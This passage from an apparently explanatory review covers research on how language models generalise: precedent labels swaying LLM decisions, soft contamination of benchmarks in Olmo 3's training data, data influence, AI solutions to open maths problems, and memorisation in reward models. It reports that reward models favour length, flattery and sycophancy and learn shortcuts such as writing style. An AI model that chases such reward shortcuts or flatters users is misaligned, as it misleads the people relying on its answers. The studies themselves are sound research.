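Changing the labels raised approval by an average of 39.1 points (33.6 in one column and 44.6 in the other). Changing the unlabelled facts lowered it by about 24 points. DeepSeek always approved the refund in the hot-water case when it appeared next to unlabelled weak cases, but never when it appeared next to unlabelled strong ones, such as a stay with no running water, which made the guest's complaint look minor.

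Some of the original precedents depended on a different part of the policy from the request, so the team wrote a second set that differed from the request only on the disputed criterion. The next table gives the results for all seven models in percentage points. Brackets mark results whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | Label effect, original set | Label effect, same criterion | Facts contrast, original set | Facts contrast, same criterion |
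|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

In both the Claude and GPT families, the label effect shrinks from the smallest model to the largest. This resembles the earlier finding that larger models rely less on similarity to examples in the prompt, although models in a family differ in more than size. An average near zero can also hide opposite effects on different requests. With the same-criterion precedents, approval labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

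Following precedent can be reasonable, since past decisions can show how a company reads a vague term, but the instructions told the models to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request. A model that only applied the criteria would score zero on both measures, and none of the seven did. The larger models mostly ignored the recorded decisions, but the facts of other people's cases still swayed them. Yao and colleagues suggest that strong precedents may raise the standard for approval or draw attention to what the request lacks. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

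Further tests suggest that DeepSeek's label effect comes from similarity. The effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was not distinguishable from zero, when the precedents were written for a different request under the same policy. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8, and telling it not to rely on them reduced it to 29.1. In another test, a keyword search chose the precedents from a store of cases. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points towards the false labels, but had no detectable effect on Opus or Sol. However, on requests that human annotators had also judged, retrieving correctly labelled cases lowered agreement with the human answer by about 20 points for Opus and 15 for Sol, compared with no precedents.

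The researchers chose the requests because they were difficult for DeepSeek, and wrote the precedents with an AI assistant, so these effects may differ in size with real case files. The experiment tested only cases placed in the prompt and changed no model's weights, so it is not evidence of how these models generalise from training signals.

### Categories without two clean features

These experiments can show what caused a system's answers to change, because researchers change one label or feature and keep everything else the same. But they must know in advance which features matter and be able to vary each separately, which is seldom possible with natural categories.

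In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied what language models know about ordinary categories. For example, aeroplanes are fast, and so are red aeroplanes, but aeroplanes with broken engines are not. There is no complete list of the details that would affect whether an aeroplane is fast. They tested 199 pairs of a category and a feature on twelve models from the Pythia and Olmo 3 families, and compared the probability each model assigned to the feature in different contexts.

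Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details, such as an aeroplane being red. The smallest Pythia model passed this check for 71.4% of pairs and two of the larger ones for 95.5%. Yet models of every size were close to chance at recognising that a relevant detail, such as a broken engine, makes the feature less likely than an irrelevant one does. Testing only irrelevant details might therefore lead someone to conclude that the larger models had learned a sound rule, even though their rule over-generalises.

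Mun and colleagues then trained a small model from scratch on children's stories with added statements about invented categories, such as that "pezzdens" are fast. When the added text only repeated the statement, the model passed the check on irrelevant details 90% of the time, but a detail that should have strengthened the association did so only 3% of the time. When the text described circumstances that strengthened or weakened the association, the model passed the check on irrelevant details 35% of the time, and a strengthening detail had the right effect 62% of the time. What the model learned about a category depended on how the training text described the association, as well as on which features went together.

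The differences between two answers to a real question are even harder to separate into clean features, because the answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone, caution and layout at once. Correcting a wrong answer also requires changing its words.

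## Searching training data to tell repeated cases from new ones

Category experiments work because researchers control which cases the learner sees. Nobody has that control over a finished language model, so a test problem that looks new may have a reworded copy in its training data. If the developer has published the data, researchers can search it for such a copy.

Developers also search training data for items from benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems they use to compare models. A high score means less if the model trained on the answers, so developers try to remove these items before training, a step they call decontamination.

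### From shared words to shared substance

The simplest method is to search for strings that a training text shares with a test item. OpenAI's filters searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such filters need little enough compute to run on a whole corpus, and they catch copies but miss rewordings. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value. Olmo 3's pretraining data include a few lines of code that do exactly this, but the code and the Chinese comment above it share almost no wording with the task.

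Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that pair by comparing embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is their cosine similarity,

(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The embedding model is separate from the model under study, so this is a distance between texts, not a distance in the studied model's internal representations. The team embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. The job took two days on eight high-end processors.

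Close embeddings don't guarantee that two problems are the same. In another MBPP task, the goal is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In one training example, it is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second, and one short algorithm solves both. Recognising this takes some understanding of programming, so the team had a language model judge the closest matches.

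The judge was looking for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same substance as a test item but different wording. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such items soft contamination.

### What the search found in Olmo 3

The team searched for duplicates of test items from four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and the murder mysteries from MuSR, in which the model must work out which of two suspects is guilty. For each test item in the two programming benchmarks, the judge examined up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets.

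Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate in the pretraining sample, as did 75.9% of CodeForces items. The nearest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces items, so checking only that match would have missed most of the items with duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the sample was small and the judge tended to overlook training problems that were more general than the test item.

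False positives could instead inflate the count of duplicates. With hundreds of candidates for each item, even a small error rate could give nearly every item a spurious duplicate. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. But a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first judge had flagged, and about 40% of the MBPP matches the team sampled were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

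Published decontamination methods removed very few of the confirmed duplicates.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

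Reward model benchmarks described as using unseen prompts have the same problem, because a string filter can't establish that a prompt is new in substance.

Some kinds of duplicate undermine a score more than others. Only 15% of the CodeForces duplicates were near-verbatim restatements, while 63% had a different problem statement but the same algorithm, as did 43% of the MBPP duplicates. A programmer who sees that an unfamiliar problem needs a familiar algorithm is arguably applying a principle. So the 76% figure shows that most of these problems were not new in substance, but it doesn't show that a model solved them by recall.

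The researchers also unexpectedly found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. They found no duplicates for MuSR, which made MuSR the most useful benchmark for the later experiments.

### Training on duplicates on purpose

A duplicate in the training data may not have affected the model. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark.

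If the model only memorised, scores should improve only on the seen half. If it learned to reason better, scores on the related benchmark should improve as well. The team uses the term shallow generalisation for the case in between, where scores improve on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

| Benchmark and training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
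|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MuSR: merely similar items | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic: merely similar items | – | 22.9% | – |
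| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP: merely similar items | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The clearest result is on MuSR, where accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, so the model had not just memorised the stories. But a program generates every MuSR mystery from a logic tree of means, motive and opportunity, so a model could learn how these stories work without getting better at other detective puzzles. In reward-model terms, this would be a shortcut that fits the whole benchmark. Some of the gain also came from the worked solutions. In a shorter run with exact copies, accuracy rose by about 21 points with solutions by Opus and about 16 with those by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

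The evidence that the learning was shallow is much weaker than the evidence that it spread to unseen items. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. A model scoring that close to chance may fail to improve for many reasons. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic items hardly helped even on the seen half, and many of the "unseen" items had already appeared in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The control for MBPP was another set of Python tasks, so it resembled its benchmark more than the other controls did. Semantic duplicates raised the score on that control by nearly 12 points, which is the opposite of shallow generalisation.

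Similar items, meaning the non-duplicates with the closest embeddings, produced no clear gain anywhere. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic doesn't explain the effect of duplicates. For MuSR, however, even the closest items in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so the experiment did not test the effect of training items that closely resemble a mystery without duplicating it.

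### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so the team also estimated how common they are in practice. About 40% of sampled MBPP matches from the closest 0.1% of the data were duplicates, or about 4 duplicates of a given test item in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). The team then took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. They trained three base models, which had no prior assistant training, on this mix and tested them on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

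| Accuracy on unseen mysteries | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The effect appeared late in Olmo 3, and was partly due to the model without duplicates getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3.5, both memorised and generalised after training on exact copies, answering every seen mystery correctly and gaining nearly 12 points on the unseen ones. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, in which memorised examples can help with other cases of the same kind.

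The duplication rate is realistic for each item but less so for the dataset as a whole. With 125 mysteries duplicated, one training example in twenty was a MuSR story, and few real datasets would contain that much of one type of puzzle. The rate came from beginners' programming exercises, which are far more common in training data than MuSR mysteries. The search found no MuSR mysteries at all. The experiment shows that a modest number of duplicates can raise a score on held-out items, but it can't show how much of any published score is due to duplicates.

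The result illustrates the weakness of testing on held-back data from the same source. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a control benchmark from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance.

### Which training items influenced an answer

A search can find training texts that resemble an answer without showing that they had any effect on it. Data-influence methods ask what would have changed if a particular document had been missing. If f(θ) is the model's response to a query and θ₋ⱼ are the weights it would have had without document j, the influence of that document is the size of the difference:

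|f(θ) − f(θ₋ⱼ)|

Feldman's definition of memorisation applies the same idea to a training example's effect on the model's answer to that example. Retraining a large model once for each document is impractical, so researchers estimate each document's effect from gradients. A text's gradient gives the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable. If the gradients of a training document and a response point the same way, training on the document also made the response more likely. A more accurate estimate also uses the Hessian, which describes how the gradients change as the weights move, but it takes much more computation.

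Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared this compute-intensive estimate of influence with BM25, a simple measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones. They used 100 prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and for each model's response they ranked the same 100,000 documents by each measure.

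For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the top 100 documents by similarity and the top 100 by influence had 11% in common. Unrelated lists would share about 0.1%, so the measures clearly agree to some extent, but most documents on each list are missing from the other. Of the top 100 documents by similarity, 34% were among the top 1,000 by influence, while only 28% of the top 100 by influence were among the top 1,000 by similarity.

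The rankings differ because BM25 compares only words, while influence depends on the model's weights. BM25 would therefore give the same result for any model that produced the same response. A document can have high influence without sharing the response's vocabulary, or low influence despite many matching words if training on it would barely have moved the weights in the relevant direction. For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked a document on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, third out of 100,000, while the influence estimate ranked it 9,772nd.

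Some of the disagreement between influence and similarity may come from error in the influence estimates. When Anders and colleagues replaced their best influence estimate with one based on gradients alone, the overlap between the top 100 lists fell from 11% to 1%. Better estimates might therefore agree more with similarity. The team did not test embeddings, which would probably match influence better than shared words do.

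In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used the influence of training examples to find where a model's stated confidence comes from. After a model answered a factual question and gave the probability that it was right, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the second group had more influence in about 56% of pairwise comparisons. A model may therefore learn how to express confidence from texts that have nothing to do with the question. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the reverse. Xia and colleagues warn that single influence scores are noisy, and the most influential example alone sometimes gave a different result from the average of all ten.

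### Problems that nobody had solved

Some researchers suspect that language models' apparent reasoning is a loose form of lookup. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls such models "universal approximate retrievers", according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). On this view, as Spiesberger and colleagues describe it, some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity. This is similarity-based generalisation applied to whole texts. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly argues that newer models imitate human reasoning more convincingly because they have more data and parameters with which to approximate language.

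No benchmark can refute this view by itself, because any search may have missed a duplicate. An unsolved problem is a better test, since its answer can't be in the training data. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026.

One was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs because some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point has many others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this. The company had tested the model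 on a collection of Erdős's problems without preparing it for this one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of the proof that assumes only two previously published theorems.

The model's construction treats the grid points as numbers of the form a + bi and replaces them with numbers from richer systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explain and comment on the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, describes why people had missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one such number system and take more and more points from it, but this gives essentially the same bound whichever system one chooses. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and used an infinite sequence of ever larger systems.

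The second case is the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, each calculated from the inputs by addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work with the model Claude Fable 5. It sends three different points to the same output, so that output does not determine the input. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

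The mathematician Terence Tao analysed the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Checking the example takes a brief calculation, but a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. The map consists of three polynomials of degree at most seven, each with at most 120 adjustable coefficients, and more than a thousand other coefficients must cancel for the example to work.

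Tao then explains the map using school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs lead to the same cubic. Yet after a small change to the cubic, you can still tell which factor was which, provided that the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common. So the map can be reversible near each point but not overall. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Such a slice exists, for reasons Tao can verify by calculation but does not find fully satisfying.

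Cook (2026) describes, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found, which is also a small piece of direct evidence about the training data.

Some problems thought to be open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two enthusiasts announced an AI solution to Erdős's problem 333 but learned within hours that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. A team led by Google DeepMind solved four problems from a list of supposedly open ones and found forgotten solutions to nine more. An unnoticed solution seems much less likely for the unit distance problem, because every mathematician in the field had thought about it, according to Noga Alon.

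### Whether recombination explains the new results

Defenders of the approximate-retrieval view can reply that the models recombined known methods, which is largely true for the unit distance problem. Number theorists had known for decades that the required sequences of number systems existed, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Timothy Gowers writes in the paper by Alon and colleagues that many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. Victor Wang thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on particular earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's write-up failed to cite closely related work. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

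But the claim does not explain what happened if it means that models blend nearby documents according to their similarity. Mathematicians writing about the problem mostly assumed that Erdős was right, so such a blend should have favoured a proof. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, observes that most of the model's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, and he credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". The decisive change, from one number system to an endless sequence of them, also went against what the closest known construction suggested. And averaging several proofs does not usually produce a proof, because every step has to follow from the ones before.

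A weaker claim, that everything in the proof has some precedent, is harder to refute, but it would also be true of much human mathematics. Gowers proposes a more informative measure: roughly, the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and go on to the sequence of number systems. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and considerably shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled a related Erdős problem. On this measure, a model can be more or less original, with no sharp line between retrieval and reasoning.

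These cases show that models can go beyond their nearest training examples, but not how often they do. Wood points out that published successes leave out all the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. A model might solve an open problem yet still answer a routine benchmark question from a near-copy in its training data.

### Closed data and answers that nobody can check

The two kinds of evidence come from different models. Researchers can search Olmo 3's training data, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training data for the models that solved the open problems, so nobody outside those companies can look for the documents closest to the new proofs. The influence studies covered models with at most 13 billion parameters. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the larger private datasets to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, partly because developers now generate reworded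 training examples.

They also raise an objection to their own project. If developers can cover all common tasks in training, it may matter little in practice whether models generalise far beyond them. Covering common tasks may be good enough for everyday programming, but it is less reassuring for safety, where the most important cases are often rare.

Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about how a model will extend its values. OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed because its problems are precise and people can check proofs. A model can therefore try thousands of combinations and discard those that fail. No comparable check exists for whether an assistant should send a doubtful email on a user's behalf, and the training signals for such decisions are mostly people's or models' judgements of other cases. A model could find a new theorem and still have learned from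 those judgements that longer answers are better. Researchers have to study the judgements themselves to find out what a model learned from them.

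## Retraining reward models with and without a given judgement

Researchers can retrain a small reward model many times, which would take too much compute with a large language model. They can therefore leave judgements out and measure the effect directly instead of estimating it. Verhoeven and colleagues did this in what they believe is the first study of memorisation in reward models.

### Two probabilities for each pair

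Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, applies Feldman's definition of memorisation to preference pairs:

counterfactual memorisation = P(correct ranking, pair in training) − P(correct ranking, pair held out)

A ranking is "correct" if it agrees with the person who judged the pair. Each probability comes from the Bradley–Terry formula and is averaged over several reward models trained on different parts of the data. Three invented pairs show why both probabilities matter, as well as the difference between them.

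| Invented pair | In training | Held out | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Checking only how well the models fit their training data would not distinguish A from B, because the models rank both correctly after training on them. Without that training, they still rank B correctly, so something they learned from other pairs covers it, but they tend to rank A incorrectly. The difference between results with and without training on a pair is also misleading on its own. It is 0.02 for both B and C, even though the models nearly always rank B correctly and usually rank C incorrectly, even after training on it.

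The team therefore plots every pair on a memorisation map, with the probability after training on the horizontal axis and the held-out probability on the vertical axis. B would be near the top right corner, A towards the bottom right and C towards the bottom left. In the real data, most pairs are near the top right, and strongly memorised pairs are rare. A pair can end up in the top right as easily when the model has learned a shortcut as when it has learned the intended principle.

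### The judgements and the training runs

The judgements come from two collections in which people talked to chatbots and compared the answers. PRISM contains about 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated each answer from 1 to 100. They saw up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models at the start of a conversation, then two at a time from the model they had rated highest. The other collection, Community Alignment, supplied about 137,000 English-language pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. One Llama model wrote all of its answers, and people only picked the best of four.

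For each dataset, the team trained reward models on 25 different subsets. Every pair was in 20 of them and missing from the other five. The team included or excluded all of a person's judgements together, because a model could otherwise learn that person's tastes from their other judgements and apply them to the held-out pair.

The reward models started from a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The team trained them for three passes through the pairs to bring out memorisation, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. The extra passes lowered that accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment (guessing would give 50%). But the team trained only a small set of added weights, about 2% of the total, which tends to reduce memorisation. The amount of memorisation in this study is therefore a poor guide to other reward models, and the kinds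 of pair the models memorised are more informative.

As a check, the team repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, omitting each pair from two of the ten runs. The larger model memorised slightly more but did little better on unseen pairs. The two models' scores for individual pairs were strongly correlated, and the same features mattered most.

### Features that predict memorisation

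To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the team described every answer with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. Most of these came from other language models and standard text-analysis software. The team added the datasets' own records, including which model wrote the answer and the rater's education. A small neural network then used the differences between the preferred and rejected answers to predict each pair's position on the map.

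On PRISM, the network explained 56% of the variance in the training probability, 52% in the held-out probability and 39% in memorisation. The figures for Community Alignment were 63%, 38% and 33%. These features therefore explain much of the reward models' behaviour, but less than half of the variation in memorisation.

The team used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it, to measure how much each group of features contributed. The table gives the average size of the contributions, ignoring their direction, and only the relative sizes matter.

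| Group of features | Dataset | In training | Held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | PRISM | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Strength of the preference | Community | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Which model wrote the answers | PRISM | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Rater's background | PRISM | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rater's background | Community | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | PRISM | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
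| Length and complexity | Community | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | PRISM | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | Community | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

### Memorising the easy pairs

The strength of a preference, or margin, is the gap between the two ratings, so someone who rates one answer 90 and the other 20 has a margin of 70. On PRISM, models fit pairs with larger margins better after training, but margin made little difference on held-out pairs except at the extremes. The models were therefore memorising the clearest preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misallocation, because a good reward model would apply general rules to obvious choices and memorise only the hard ones. They suggest that a model can safely widen the score gap on an uncontroversial pair, which lowers the training penalty without helping much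 on new cases.

The set-up may have produced some of this effect. On PRISM, the training loss included the margin, grouped into four levels. The developers of Llama 2, who used the same technique, found that it helped on clear pairs and hurt on close ones. The loss for Community Alignment had no margin term, yet the effect was at least as strong. But the team could estimate margins in that dataset only where several people had judged the same answers. When those people disagree, no single set of scores can fit all their choices, so a small margin guarantees a worse fit in training.

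It's also debatable whether a reward model should memorise close calls. A person who rates two answers 61 and 59 might reverse the order the next day. Feldman's case for memorising assumes that a label is probably right, but the label for such a pair may be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

### Which model wrote the answer, and who judged it

On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 language models in much the same order as users' ratings did, with a rank correlation of more than 0.8. In effect, the reward models learned which styles users usually preferred and memorised the exceptions. When users preferred an answer from an unpopular language model to one from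 a popular one, the reward models did much worse if they had not trained on that pair, and only moderately worse if they had.

This shortcut has some basis, since better models do write better answers on average. But it fails when a strong model makes a mistake, which is when a judge is most useful. It also can't help when one model wrote both answers, and the reward models did worse on those PRISM pairs. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because all the answers come from the model in training.

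Community Alignment contains no such clue, because one model wrote all the responses. The reward models did much worse there on unseen judgements by people with at most a secondary education. The team found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed. But unlike the others, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had aimed at people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a by-product of how the data was collected.

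That conclusion is less secure than the one about writing style. Recruitment wave and education overlap almost completely, so the analysis can't separate their effects. People in this group may also have had different preferences from everyone else, which would make their judgements harder to predict whichever wave they joined in.

### A rule with memorised exceptions

The reward models did well on unseen pairs when the person had preferred the longer, more complex answer, and badly when the person had preferred the shorter, simpler one. Training on a pair reduced the influence of length on its ranking. The models also generalised readily to pairs in which the preferred answer did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which the user preferred a refusal. Community Alignment contained too few refusals to test this.

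Invented probabilities illustrate how this differs from memorisation or from a length rule alone. A "long winner" is a pair in which the person preferred the longer answer.

| Invented reward model | Long winner, in training | Long winner, held out | Short winner, in training | Short winner, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only memorises | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Only applies the length rule | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
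| Applies the rule and memorises exceptions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The findings of Verhoeven and colleagues resemble the bottom row. A single reward model can therefore both memorise and apply a general rule. The rule gives the right preference for the many pairs that fit it, and memorising the rest lowers the training penalty further. The model has memorised nothing about a new pair, so it applies the rule. A developer who looked only at the training pairs would see that the model often prefers short answers where people did, and might conclude that it had learned when brevity is better.

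Memorising these exceptions also seems to have helped the models little with similar cases. Each training set contained other pairs with short winners, yet the models still did badly on short winners they had not seen.

To find patterns without choosing features in advance, the team also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal representation into a few active features, and had GPT-5 describe what each feature responded to. On PRISM, the pairs that models ranked correctly whether or not they had trained on them tended to have long, neutral, compliant answers. In the most heavily memorised pairs, the preferred answer was brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling scores often concerned political controversies, where people with different views would choose different answers. The patterns in Community Alignment were much less distinct.

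### Limits of the retraining study

The scores for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was held out only five times. If a pair's probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 from run to run, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.09. An error of that size would hardly matter for the invented pair A, but it would make B's score of 0.02 indistinguishable from zero. Holding out all of a person's judgements together could also mix the effect of a pair with the effect of its rater, although the scores varied much more within one person's judgements than between people.

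The feature analysis finds only associations. A longer answer may also be more complete, so the analysis can't show whether a reward model responds to length or content. Both datasets consist of conversations, and both reward models were small by current standards. The team didn't test judgements by AI systems or direct preference optimisation.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to test how particular features affect reward models' scores. They had a language model make answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, then rewrite each result without the added feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

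The reward models had all trained on the same public data. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, people chose that answer only 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. The models turned slight tendencies in the data into much stronger preferences. Lists were an exception, since people liked them about as much as the models did. People may also have noticed the other features more in rewritten answers than in ordinary ones.

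Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features the models had not favoured too strongly before.

Overcorrection also appears in leading reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding and sometimes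 chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

To test how the models represent length, Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal states for the long correct answers and subtracted the average for the short ones. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each internal state h before the model computed its score:

h − (p · h)p

This reduced the length bias without making the models less accurate. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. That model's preference for long answers therefore depended largely on one internal feature, as we would expect from rule-based generalisation.

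The same method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. On questions a reward model otherwise got right, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without also making the model less likely to agree with users who were right. Sycophancy had explained very little in the analysis by Verhoeven and colleagues, so a weak association in ordinary conversations doesn't mean a reward model is free of a bias.

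Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models' scores depended on how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This modest effect supports the finding about model identity in larger reward models.

### Biases that nobody thought to test

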